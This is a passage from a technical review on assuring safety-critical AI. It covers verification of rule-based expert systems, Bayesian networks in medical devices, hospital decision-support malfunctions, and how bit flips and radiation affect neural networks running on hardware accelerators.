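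| Probabilistic models | 38%, all Bayesian networks | About 9%, including filters |
| Decision trees and random forests | 3 works | 2 papers explicitly developing safety-critical AI with decision trees |

The two reviews differ substantially only on probabilistic models, and the search terms explain much of that difference. Wang and Chung combined one of four AI terms ("artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "neural network" or "Bayesian") with one of four properties and one of four descriptions of a critical system. Bayesian methods therefore had their own search term, while decision trees and expert systems had none, so it would be risky to conclude from the number of Bayesian papers that engineers prefer these methods to rules.

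Wang and Chung searched for the properties "dependability", "safety", "reliability" and "verification & validation", so their search included the subjects that Silva Neto and colleagues had tried to exclude. They put 23 of their 35 Bayesian papers under dependability, reliability and availability. Without those 23, Bayesian networks would make up 12 of 69 works, or about 17%. This correction is rough because a paper listed under reliability may also discuss safety. It removes more than half of the difference between the reviews, but Bayesian networks still have nearly twice the share that all probabilistic models have in Silva Neto and colleagues' review.

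Much of the rest probably comes from a disagreement about what the AI is for. In many of the Bayesian papers, the network is a tool for studying some other system. For example, Cai and colleagues used one to estimate the reliability of the control system for a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an undersea oil well in an emergency. Silva Neto and colleagues did not read in full any such paper they had labelled only as an offline aid to safety assurance. They did include work by Douthwaite and Kelly, also among the 92, on assuring systems that depend on a Bayesian network while in use, such as an alarm in an intensive care unit.

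The reviews are not entirely independent either. Silva Neto and colleagues included Wang and Chung's article, published online in December 2021, among the papers they reviewed. They noticed that older techniques, including decision trees and probabilistic models, had become more common in the high-quality papers of 2022. They attributed most of this increase to literature reviews that covered those techniques, including Wang and Chung's. Part of the newer review's apparent breadth therefore comes from other reviews rather than from new methods for assuring the older kinds of AI.

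Wang and Chung's search also tests whether research on AI hardware was missed only because it is described with the word "reliability". They searched for that word together with "neural network", which should have made a paper on failures in an AI chip easier to find. But none of their headings concerns AI built in hardware, and the 2017 paper by Li and colleagues is not among their 92. They may have found it and excluded it, since they discarded computer science papers that were not about applying AI to safety-critical systems. Either way, adding "reliability" did not bring AI hardware into the review, whose search terms included no word for a chip.

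## How are knowledge-based systems assured, and what does a review of machine learning alone miss?

Recent reviews contain little on assuring written rules, but engineers have worked on the problem since the 1980s, usually under the name "verification and validation of expert systems". Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Much of this work is older than the papers in recent reviews and uses different vocabulary, so an engineer who starts from a review of machine learning is unlikely to find it.

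### Three parts and their faults

A failure can start in the stored rules, known as the knowledge base, in the reasoning procedure, which many engineers call an inference engine, or in the input facts. On the driverless train, the fact that a small obstacle lies ahead comes from the camera network. If the network has misread a large obstacle as a small one, the system can apply every rule correctly and still order the wrong response. The reasoning procedure can contain a programming error, as any software can. But developers often reuse one procedure with many knowledge bases, which gives them more chances to find its errors. The knowledge base is usually new for each application, and it has its own kinds of fault:

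| Fault | Example on the train | How engineers can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Someone typed a speed limit of 400 km/h instead of 40 | Expert review and test scenarios |
| Missing rule | No rule covers a large obstacle at low speed | Completeness check |
| Conflicting rules | One rule applies the brakes while another keeps the speed | Consistency check |
| Circular rules | A section of track counts as closed because it is occupied, and as occupied because it is closed | Tracing which rules feed which |
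| Outdated rule | The stopping distances date from before the operator changed the brakes | Review after every change to the train or line |
| Correct rule outside its domain | The train uses rules for a flat line on a steep one | Comparing the stated operating conditions with the real ones |

All of these are systematic faults, so every train with the same knowledge base has them. With the circular pair, one false report of a train on the section could keep that section closed indefinitely, because each conclusion supports the other.

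Engineers can find missing, conflicting and circular rules by examining the knowledge base on its own. To find the other three, they have to compare it with the railway.

### Checking twelve cases

Suppose a simplified rule base for the train has three inputs. There is no obstacle, a small one or a large one. The speed is either up to 40 km/h or over it, and visibility is either good or poor. An engineer has written three rules:

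- **Rule 1:** if there is any obstacle and the speed is over 40 km/h, brake.
- **Rule 2:** if there is a small obstacle, sound the horn and keep the speed.
- **Rule 3:** if there is no obstacle and visibility is good, proceed.

Each rule looks sensible by itself. The engineer can check them together in five steps:

1. List every value that each input can take.
2. Write out every combination of values. Here there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.
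3. Beside each combination, write down every rule whose conditions it meets.
4. Mark each combination with no rule as a gap.
5. Mark each combination whose rules give incompatible orders as a conflict.

This is the result:

| Obstacle | Speed | Good visibility | Poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 40 km/h | Rule 3: proceed | **No rule** |
| None | Over 40 km/h | Rule 3: proceed | **No rule** |
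| Small | Up to 40 km/h | Rule 2: horn, keep speed | Rule 2: horn, keep speed |
| Small | Over 40 km/h | **Rules 1 and 2 conflict** | **Rules 1 and 2 conflict** |
| Large | Up to 40 km/h | **No rule** | **No rule** |
| Large | Over 40 km/h | Rule 1: brake | Rule 1: brake |

Rules 1 and 2 apply to four cases each, and Rule 3 applies to two. Two cases fall under both Rule 1 and Rule 2, so the rules cover eight of the twelve cases and the other four have no rule. Two of the eight covered cases have conflicting orders.

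In the faulty cases, the train's behaviour depends on the reasoning procedure. If the procedure uses the first rule that matches, the train brakes for a small obstacle at high speed. If somebody then moves Rule 2 to the top of the file, the train keeps its speed, although no rule's wording has changed. Some procedures prefer the most specific rule, but that doesn't settle this conflict, because Rule 1 has more conditions while Rule 2 applies to a narrower class of obstacles. In the cases with no rule, the train needs a default. If the default is to carry on as before, the train will continue towards a large obstacle at 40 km/h.

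The engineer fixes the rules by restricting Rule 2 to speeds up to 40 km/h and adding two more, so that every case has exactly one order. The first new rule is to brake for a large obstacle at up to 40 km/h, and the second is to slow down if there is no obstacle but visibility is poor.

The train could still kill someone under the repaired rules. If the camera network classes a child as a small obstacle, Rule 2 keeps the train moving at 40 km/h, and the rules still pass the check because they are complete and consistent. Completeness also depends on the list made in the first step. If the network can report that it is unsure, the obstacle input has four values instead of three, which makes 16 cases. The four new cases have no rule unless "any obstacle" includes an uncertain one.

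Listing every case soon becomes impractical because twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations. A program can instead compare rules in pairs, which for 200 rules means 19,900 comparisons, and a logic solver can search for a combination of inputs that meets no rule's conditions. Comparing pairs can miss conflicts that appear only after several rules have fired in sequence. To find these conflicts and any circular rules, the program has to link each rule to every rule that uses its conclusion and follow the links.

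### The nuclear industry's guidelines

Nuclear engineers needed such checks as early as the 1980s. Silva Neto and colleagues note that operators could use the output of fault-diagnosis systems from that decade to decide on preventive maintenance and emergency actions. The operator still made the decision, but a missing rule could delay it and an incorrect rule could mislead the operator.

The nuclear industry first looked at how far it could use conventional software techniques to check expert systems. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications* concluded that progress in checking expert systems, combined with suitable conventional techniques, was enough to develop a verification and validation method for nuclear plants. A 1990 conference paper, *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry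 applications*, identified certification of the knowledge base as the main concern and predicted that it would need new techniques.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the institute then jointly funded a larger project by the contractor SAIC. Its main product was *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316). The eighth volume is a bibliography by Miller, Hayes and Mirsky (March 1995). The user's manual contains 16 packages of guidelines and 11 sets of procedures. SAIC organised them by class of system, phase of development and component under examination, so a developer can look up what to do with a knowledge base at a particular stage.

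Another volume covers validation scenarios, which are situations that test whether a system gives the right answer. SAIC sorted them into five categories, called plant, test, basics, code and licensing. A sixth category, regression, consists of trusted scenarios from the other five that developers rerun after a change to check that the system still handles them. The team applied its method for choosing scenarios to two expert systems for nuclear utilities. It also suggested generating scenarios directly from the knowledge base, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission record of that volume. This is a good way to exercise every rule, but it is not enough by itself because it misses situations that no rule covers. For example, the train's original three rules would never generate a scenario with a large obstacle at low speed.

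NASA had a similar programme. Douthwaite's (2018) doctoral thesis, *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, describes work there by Culbert and colleagues on rule-based expert systems. They found that developers often could not write a full specification at the start. Some expert systems address problems with no single correct answer, only more or less adequate ones. They therefore suggested a development cycle in which requirements and tests change together over several rounds. This makes verification harder, because the specification changes while engineers are checking the system against it.

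Douthwaite says that research on assuring expert systems faded as interest in AI generally declined in the late 1980s. The nuclear project shows that this research continued somewhat longer in at least one industry. But the guidelines predate the period that Tambon and colleagues searched. Silva Neto and colleagues' search was also unlikely to find them, because they are a contractor's report rather than a journal or conference paper, and their title contains none of the 15 safety phrases.

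### Knowledge with probabilities attached

Rules like the train's give one definite order, which suits medical diagnosis poorly. A doctor usually has several possible explanations for a patient's symptoms and re-ranks them when a test result arrives. Douthwaite explains that researchers developed Bayesian networks because early expert systems struggled with this kind of reasoning. Hawkins and McDermid, in *The Use of Bayesian Networks in Critical Applications*, say the networks are particularly common in medical diagnosis. For example, a network might link a patient's true heart rate to readings from three machines. If one reading disagrees with the other two, the network can still estimate the true rate by weighing all three.

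Douthwaite and Kelly, who supervised the thesis, proposed a process for developing safety-critical systems that use these networks. As Silva Neto and colleagues summarise it, the process has five steps:

1. Select the datasets and assess whether they suit the application.
2. Build the network by choosing its variables, links and probabilities.
3. Define the algorithms that will compute its answers.
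4. Select the modelling frameworks and tools.
5. Maintain the system after deployment.

They tried the process on an intensive care alarm system whose Bayesian network had 37 variables and about 500 parameters. They found the results promising but wanted a more systematic account of how Bayesian networks fail and a better way to trace safety analysis results to high-level requirements.

The thesis partly covers both. Some of the failures it describes resemble faults in rules. If developers record heart rate only as low, normal or high, the network cannot learn that a very high rate points to a different disorder than a high one. Adding more categories can also make its answers worse, because each category then has fewer examples. Other failures come from the algorithms. Some algorithms estimate probabilities by random sampling, and a poor estimate can produce the wrong diagnosis even if the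 network is sound.

Douthwaite's main case study is a hypothetical device that monitors intensive-care patients and gives them drugs without supervision. Douthwaite first rates how badly each failure would affect the patient. Failing to give epinephrine to someone in anaphylactic shock is catastrophic. Failing to give morphine for discomfort is minor, but giving morphine when the patient doesn't need it is hazardous. Douthwaite then calculates how strongly each variable in the network influences the outputs that matter for safety.

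Taking account of how variables influence one another changed some priorities considerably. The pulmonary capillary wedge pressure started at the lowest of five levels of criticality because no treatment function used it directly, but it rose to the highest level because of its influence on other variables. The patient's history rose by two levels, while a variable for disconnected equipment stayed at the lowest level. A reviewer reading the program's code would be unlikely to find these influences, because they come from the links and probabilities in the network.

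The thesis also gives an example of checking whether a probability is accurate enough. Suppose the developers have 100 patient records, of which 33 show a condition and 67 do not. The network would use 67% as the probability that a patient doesn't have the condition, but a different hundred records would probably give a different figure. A standard formula puts the true value between 57.3% and 75.4% with 95% confidence, and between 50.5% and 80.1% with 99.9% confidence. Using a technique by Chan and colleagues, Douthwaite found that the figure would affect the decision to treat only if it fell below 50% or rose above 81%. Both ranges lie inside those limits, so 100 records are enough for this parameter, though the 99.9% range only just fits. However, the check varies one parameter at a time, and a network with 500 parameters could have small errors in many of them at once.

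The process still needs a trial on a real product. Douthwaite built the case study from public material because the intended application, health monitoring for an uncrewed aircraft, was sensitive. The system in the case study is also part knowledge-based and part machine learning, because experts supplied the structure of its network and the probabilities were learned from data. The quality of the training data therefore matters. If experts supply the probabilities too, developers have to check for other errors. Douthwaite notes that experts contradict themselves and can seriously misjudge how likely something is.

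### Malfunctions in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best field evidence on written rules. Their clinical decision support systems compare a patient's record with rules and alert the doctor when, for example, a test is due. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, then surveyed other hospitals for similar problems.

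Healthcare Innovation's *CMIOs Report Frequent Clinical Decision Support Tool Malfunctions, Survey Finds* describes four malfunctions. One rule reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped working when another system's internal identifier for the drug changed. An alert for lead screening in children stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. An upgrade to the hospital's record software set off many spurious alerts. A fault in an external system for classifying drugs led to suggestions of antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients already taking one.

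Only the lead-screening case involved a change to the rule itself. The thyroid rule was medically correct throughout, and a check for gaps and conflicts among the rules would have passed it both before and after the identifier changed. Checking that every identifier in the rules still exists in the current drug dictionary might have caught the problem. Wright and colleagues found that alerts that fail to fire are particularly difficult to detect. Doctors can complain about pointless alerts but have no reason to suspect a fault when they receive none.

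The survey went to chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical computing. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* reports that 93% of the 29 respondents had experienced at least one malfunction and that two-thirds had them at least once a year. Respondents could name several causes, and Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* gives these shares:

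| Cause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Upgrade of the electronic health record software | 62% |
| Change to underlying codes or data fields | 62% |
| Accidental enabling or disabling of a rule | 41% |
| Upgrade of another clinical system | 34% |
| Database corruption or another system malfunction | 24% |

With only 29 respondents, these percentages are rough. Officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more willing to answer, which would make the problem look more common than it is. But officers couldn't report malfunctions they hadn't noticed, which would have the opposite effect. The survey counts hospitals with a malfunction, not how often a given alert fails or how many patients suffer as a result. The legal article *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* says that people have attributed serious clinical lapses to these systems and that some of those lapses harmed patients. It distinguishes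 errors that a confusing screen encourages from errors in the system itself.

Later studies found similar causes. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports the same patterns across different organisations and record systems, including problems when staff moved rules from one computing environment to another. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving the way a drug enters the body. Some produced false alerts and others missed real problems. A common cause was that a list of routes included some that do not carry the drug through the whole body, so a rule meant for tablets might also fire for a skin cream.

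For the train, this means an unchanged rule base can become unsafe when something around it changes. If an update to the camera network renamed "small obstacle" as "minor obstacle", Rule 2 would never fire again.

### Is a rule base just ordinary software?

A reviewer could defend leaving out knowledge-based systems by arguing that they are ordinary software, which existing standards already cover. A rule base normally gives the same answer from the same facts, and an engineer can read every line of it. SAIC says that most of the techniques in its user's manual work for both conventional software and expert systems. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission record of the volume on the reasons behind the guidelines, the guidelines can apply to conventional software and all kinds of AI systems. The hospital cases also support the argument, since software upgrades and changed identifiers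 can break almost any program.

A knowledge-based system's reasoning procedure can draw conclusions that no programmer wrote out. Suppose one engineer writes a rule that leaves on the line make the rails slippery, and another writes a rule that slippery rails and an obstacle require an emergency stop. Together, the rules trigger an emergency stop for any obstacle when there are leaves on the line. If the first engineer meant slightly slippery and the second meant icy, neither rule is wrong by itself, but the train will stop too violently. Ordinary programs can also behave in ways their authors didn't expect, so the difference is partly one of degree. It grows with the number of rules and the length of the chains of reasoning that connect them.

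The reply is stronger when applied to the tests that DO-178C requires for decisions in the code. The code of a reasoning procedure may contain only a few dozen decisions, and a handful of rules could exercise them all. The developer could then load a thousand more rules without changing a line of code, and the earlier test results would be almost no evidence of what the system will now do. Douthwaite makes the same argument about Bayesian networks. Programming the software well does not correct an error in the network it runs, just as calculating carefully does not correct the errors in Newton's laws at very high speeds.

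DO-178C has provisions for data that affect how a program behaves, and a developer could probably treat a rule base as such data. But engineers would still need a method for finding gaps and conflicts in it. The nuclear project found some evidence that conventional practice lacked some of the necessary methods. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission record, the project's survey of expert-system techniques identified four ways of testing without running the program that an earlier, comprehensive review of conventional techniques had not included. However, the two fields share many more techniques than these four, and conventional software engineering has gained many new tools since 1995.

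The objection is therefore mostly right about small rule bases, because a programmer could write the train's twelve cases as ordinary code and test every one. The objection is much weaker for a large knowledge base in which rules use the conclusions of other rules. The developer can apply an existing software standard to the reasoning procedure and to change management, but the knowledge base needs a separate analysis. The European aviation regulator's decision to add symbolic AI to its draft guidance is consistent with this view.

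### Which machine learning methods carry over?

Checks of training data are the clearest example of a method that does not carry over to a purely hand-written rule base, which has no training data. Silva Neto and colleagues point out that all the development processes they discuss include dataset assurance. One of these, by Salay and Czarnecki, has four steps: assess the data, assess how well the model generalises, verify the model formally, and repeat the formal verification periodically in service. An engineer with a rule base could use the last two steps but would have to replace the first. For the second, the engineer would need test cases from somebody who did not write the rules.

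Several other methods have a rough equivalent:

| Method for machine learning | Nearest equivalent for written rules |
|---|---|
| Check that training data are representative and correctly labelled | Trace each rule to its source and have a second expert review it |
| Test on examples kept out of training | Test on scenarios that the rules' authors did not choose |
| Detect inputs unlike the training data | Detect cases that no rule covers, or conditions outside the stated domain |
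| Measure how much of a neural network the tests activate | Measure how many rules, and chains of rules, the tests fire |
| Use a separate tool to explain an answer | Record which rules fired and in what order |

Some methods work for both machine learning and knowledge-based systems with little change. Engineers can test either type in simulation without looking inside it, or restrict its output with a safety envelope. The logic solvers that researchers use to verify neural networks can also search a rule base for gaps and conflicts, usually with much less computation. So the review by Tambon and colleagues could give the engineer responsible for the train's rules some useful tools. But the engineer would have to look elsewhere to learn how to question experts, find circular rules, and recheck the rule base whenever the camera network's labels change.

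## What changes when AI is implemented in hardware?

Engineers usually train and test a neural network on computers with far more memory and power than are available on a train. Before the driverless train's camera network can run on its FPGA, they have to store the network's numbers in fewer bits, convert it into a circuit or a list of instructions, and load the result into the chip. Each step can introduce a fault that the tested network didn't have. The chip can also fail physically, and the consequences depend heavily on which network it is running.

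### From trained network to working chip

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a very wide range. Chips calculate faster and use less energy with short whole numbers, so engineers often convert the network to 8 bits, which is called quantisation. They choose a scale and round each value to a multiple of it. At a scale of 1/128, for example, they store 0.5 as 64. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so at this scale anything above 127/128 becomes 127/128. If the engineers chose the scale after looking only at daytime pictures, headlights at night might produce values outside the range it covers, which would be a systematic fault.

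Conversion harms some networks much more than others. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) tested three versions of a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. The versions differed in their activation function, the calculation each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, however large they are. Sigmoid maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1, and hard sigmoid approximates this with straight lines.

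The team pruned each network, removing its less useful parts, and converted the rest to 8 bits for an FPGA board. They scored each version out of 100 by how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones. The ReLU version's score fell from 88.54 to 88.37. The sigmoid version's score fell from 84.75 to 80.96, even after some extra training to recover the loss.

A network's overall score can stay the same after conversion even if the network has become more dangerous. The train's converted network, for example, might recognise more buildings but fewer people. Engineers therefore need to run the same pictures through the original and converted networks and compare the results for each kind of object.

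Developers can build a circuit for one particular network, or compile the network into instructions for a general AI accelerator that they configure on an FPGA. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) compiled the 27 layers of a small image classifier into 101,840 instructions. Their system therefore falls between a program and a dedicated circuit.

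A compiler error might drop an operation. A circuit can also be too slow, so that one part reads a result before another has finished it. Design tools check this timing. In Memon and colleagues' circuit, each step had 10 nanoseconds, and the slowest path finished with about half a nanosecond to spare. To check the compiler, engineers can simulate the converted network on a computer and compare its numbers with the chip's. If the simulation rounds the same way as the chip, whole-number results should match exactly, so any difference reveals a fault. Memon and colleagues confirmed that their board classified all ten of their test images correctly. That gave them a reference for an experiment, but ten images would be far too few to show that a safety-critical device matches its model.

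The loading software could load outdated weights or put the correct ones in the wrong place. An FPGA also stores the layout of its circuit in memory, and in many FPGA models a random bit flip there can rewire the circuit until someone reloads the layout. In Memon and colleagues' design, the design tool marked 42.8% of the roughly 31 million layout bits as essential, meaning that a flip in one of them could affect the circuit.

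| Step | Systematic fault | Random fault | Evidence that the chip matches the tested network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening the numbers | A scale that cuts off large values | A bit flip on the computer doing the conversion | The same pictures through both versions, compared for each kind of object |
| Compiling or building the circuit | A dropped operation, or a path that is too slow | A bit flip on the computer running the tools | Number-by-number comparison with a simulation, plus a timing check |
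| Loading into memory | Old weights, or weights in the wrong place | A flip in a stored weight or in the circuit layout | Reading the memory back and comparing it with the original |
| Running | One picture overwrites another before the chip has finished with it | A flip during a calculation, or a worn-out part | Known test pictures at intervals, and repeated calculations that must agree |

These checks let engineers apply their earlier test results to the chip, but a chip that passes all of them will still reproduce every mistake the trained network makes.

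### What one flipped bit can do

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The exponent sets a power of two, and the computer adds 127 to it before storing it. A weight of 0.5 is 2 to the power of −1, so the computer stores its exponent as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits adds 128, which makes the stored exponent 254 and the weight 2 to the power of 127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

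Most chips store signed whole numbers in a format called two's complement. In its 8-bit version, the first bit counts for −128 and the others count for 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so 64 is 01000000. Flipping the first bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64. This flip changes a weight stored at a scale of 1/128 from 0.5 to −0.5.

| Format | Original value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
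| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 32-bit floating point | 1 | Highest exponent bit | Infinity |
| 32-bit floating point | 1.5 | Highest exponent bit | "Not a number", an error value |
| 32-bit floating point | 2.5 | Highest exponent bit | Almost zero |
| 8-bit two's complement | 64 | Lowest bit | 65 |
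| 8-bit two's complement | 64 | Sign bit | −64 |

The most damaging bit flip does much more harm in a 32-bit floating-point number than in an 8-bit number, but a typical flip may do more harm in the 8-bit number. In the floating-point number, 23 of the 32 bits hold the fraction, and flips in those bits caused almost no errors in the activation-function study. An 8-bit number has fewer bits that can flip harmlessly.

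A bit flip that makes a weight enormous may still have no effect, because the weight multiplies an input that is often zero after a ReLU. If the weight was −0.5, the flip makes it hugely negative, and the next ReLU may turn the result into zero, so the network loses one feature. A positive weight with a positive input is more dangerous because the huge result continues through the network.

The effect of a bit flip in the last layer is easy to predict. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, studied a ReLU network that sorts pixels into six classes. Its last layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to the score of each class. If the highest exponent bit of a positive bias flips, the network assigns every pixel to that class, and if the bias is negative, it never assigns a pixel to that class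 again. The number of pixels that change therefore depends on how common the class is. The researchers calculated that such a flip would change 37.29% of pixels on average, and measured 34%. On the train, the same kind of flip could stop the network from ever reporting a particular class, such as people or sky.

The most sensitive numbers in that network were in layers that rescale the values passing through. Many of the scaling factors are close to 1, where the bit flip can produce infinity or "not a number". Almost any calculation that uses one of these error values produces another, so an error value that started in the deepest layers could spoil the whole output, even though those layers contributed practically nothing to the answer.

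Other networks are vulnerable in different layers. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) corrupted one layer at a time in five image classifiers that used 16-bit numbers. When one number in a hundred was corrupted, faults in AlexNet's second layer reduced its accuracy by an average of 57.85 percentage points. VGG16 was most vulnerable in its last layer, where faults reduced accuracy by 18.25 points. The team then corrupted one number in ten across whole networks. Flipping bits among the lowest four left average accuracy at about 80%, the same as without faults, while flipping the sign bit reduced it to about 46%.

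These fault rates are far higher than natural rates on the ground. The 2024 study by Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cites two estimates. The first, a flip rate for a single memory bit, works out at about one flip a month for ten million 32-bit weights. The second is a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month for a network of about that size. The second estimate is about ten times lower, but it would still mean about ten flips a month in a fleet of a hundred trains. The study also cites a deliberate attack that disabled an 8-bit network by flipping only 13 of its 93 million bits.

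### Injecting faults into the program or the circuit

Natural bit flips are too rare to wait for, so researchers inject faults on purpose and count how often the system's answer changes. The two software tools for this in Silva Neto and colleagues' review, TensorFI and BinFI, are older ones. TensorFI's developers ran 1,000 random injections for each setting and input. BinFI, from 2019, searched for the bits that matter to safety and needed much less computing than random injection. Neither tool accounts for how a chip stores and moves values.

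On a chip, a weight might stay in one register for a few steps and then move to a neighbouring unit, so a single bit flip in the hardware can corrupt many results or none. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) compared faults in the program's values with faults in the circuit's registers. They simulated a systolic array, which is a grid of small calculating units that pass numbers to their neighbours. They ran ten 8-bit image classifiers on an 8 × 8 grid and injected about 42 million faults in total, counting a fault as critical if it changed the network's top answer.

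| Network | Critical faults, injected into the program | Critical faults, injected into the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% |
| Average of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

Injecting faults into the program overstated vulnerability by a factor of 5.3 on average, but the error varied widely between networks. DeiT-T appeared almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in the program-level test, but slightly less vulnerable than MobileNetV2 in the circuit-level test.

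The circuit simulation also included control signals, which have no counterpart in the program. One signal marks a calculating unit's inputs as valid. If it flips to 0, the unit skips a multiplication. Another makes a unit take over the running total of the unit above. If it flips to 1 at the wrong time, the error travels down the whole column, so faults near the top do the most damage. A designer who could protect only some of the units would therefore start with the top rows, but testing the program would not reveal this.

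By contrast, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) found in *Thales* that software tools greatly underestimate how much accuracy a network loses to hardware faults. One problem is that the tools treat every value in the network as equally likely to have a bit flipped. A value that stays on the chip longer is more likely to be affected, and in the networks they examined, these chances differed by orders of magnitude. They checked their method using more than 2.6 billion simulated circuit faults.

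Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each team included. Tyagi and colleagues counted faults in the controllers that run the whole accelerator. These faults usually crash the accelerator, so the network gives no answer. Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the grid and injected faults there.

*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with permanent faults, such as a bit stuck at 1 in a graphics processor. Corrupting a neural network's weights never crashed the program, but when the researchers altered its instructions to imitate a faulty processor, up to 47.5% of the faults caused a crash or a hang. Three techniques for protecting networks also ranked differently under the two methods. For the network ResNet18, tests on the weights suggested that protection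 made little difference, but the more realistic tests showed that two of the three techniques increased the share of wrong answers.

Engineers can't correct software test results with a fixed factor, because the tests may be too pessimistic for one system and too optimistic for another. The tests can still find sensitive layers with little effort, but an estimate for a particular product requires a model of its chip.

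### Testing with real particles

Researchers can also put a working chip in a particle beam. Beam tests are closer to real conditions than simulations are, but they reveal little about how a fault spreads inside the chip (*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, 2025).

Memon and colleagues exposed an FPGA board to protons while it repeatedly classified the same ten pictures, in blocks of 100 answers. They reloaded the circuit and the weights between blocks. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird. The program kept running at its normal speed. The operating system's log, a test of 0.5% of the memory and occasional power readings all looked normal. The scheduled reload then ended the block, so nobody knows how long the wrong answers would have continued.

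Seven other faults stopped the work, and fixing them took anything from restarting a program to switching the power off and on. A watchdog, which raises an alarm when a program stops responding, could have caught these seven but not the bird errors. Catching those would have required checking the system's answers, for example by testing it with a known picture at regular intervals.

One wrong bias value could make the classifier answer "bird" every time, but the team did not identify the cause of the repeated bird answers. All nine events, including a second case of wrong answers, happened when a wide beam covered the memory and other parts of the board as well as the chip. None happened when a narrower beam was aimed mainly at the chip. This suggests that testing the chip alone could miss important faults. However, all the wide-beam runs came later, when the board had already absorbed more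 radiation, so the memory may not be the cause.

The same kind of test has also been run on neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells. Their artificial neurons send short pulses, called spikes, whose timing carries information. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) put a spiking network on an FPGA whose circuit layout resists radiation, to concentrate on the network's own memory. They counted 492 bit flips in that memory during about seven hours of neutron exposure with learning switched off. The network was using only 3.9% of the memory, and its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits stayed at about 82% in runs of about 20 minutes.

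Longer runs of about four hours were less reassuring, because accuracy collapsed suddenly in two of the six. A simulation based on the measured flip rate predicted gradual decline and didn't explain these collapses. It also suggested that a network that keeps learning in service can partly repair itself. Self-repair would help a satellite that nobody can reach, but continued learning also makes the network drift away from the version that engineers tested, so comparing it with the original would no longer show that it is safe.

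Some spiking chips use analogue circuits, which represent a value with a continuous quantity such as a voltage. The value can drift as well as flip. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) collects fault types from digital and analogue designs for a tool that injects them into simulated networks. A dead neuron never fires, a saturated one fires all the time, and one with a shifted threshold fires too easily or not easily enough. A test that only flipped bits would miss slow drift.

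### What protection costs

Engineers can protect a calculation from errors by running it twice. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator for satellites that can split into two halves. In its safe mode, both halves do the same calculation at slightly different times, and the accelerator repeats the step if their results differ. The small controller has three copies, and a majority vote decides its output.

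The team ran a single network layer on a detailed simulation of the logic gates and injected 100,000 faults in each scenario. Protection reduced the share of faults that produced a wrong result from 6.5–7.6% to about 0.2%. The extra circuitry makes the accelerator 15% larger, and the safe mode cuts its speed by 48%. Operators can switch the safe mode off for less critical work, such as finding clouds in pictures. Like any duplication, the design does not protect against a shared systematic fault, such as a badly chosen scale.

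Debnath and colleagues tried a method with lower overhead, assigning each layer to one of two accelerators according to how sensitive it was to faults. With random bit flips in one number in ten, the method raised average accuracy from 47.49% to 57.30% and used about 2% more time and 3% more energy. But they estimated the time and energy with models of the chips and have not yet tested the method on physical chips.

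Developers can also change the network itself. In the activation-function study, the team flipped single bits and measured the average share of pixels whose label changed:

| Activation function | Pixels changed, 32-bit network | Pixels changed, after pruning and quantisation | Overlap score on the FPGA | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.21% | 0.76% | 88.37 | 22.68 |
| Sigmoid | 2.55% | 0.14% | 80.96 | 0.59 |
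| Hard sigmoid | 2.30% | 0.24% | 80.72 | 19.83 |

Sigmoid and hard sigmoid limit the damage from bit flips because no neuron can pass on a value above 1. Sigmoid was too slow to be practical on this board because the accelerator can't compute it. Hard sigmoid was almost as fast as ReLU and about three times as resistant to flips after conversion, but it labelled the scenes less accurately even without flips. If flips are rare, a train using this network might be less safe overall, because the network would make more mistakes when the chip was working correctly.

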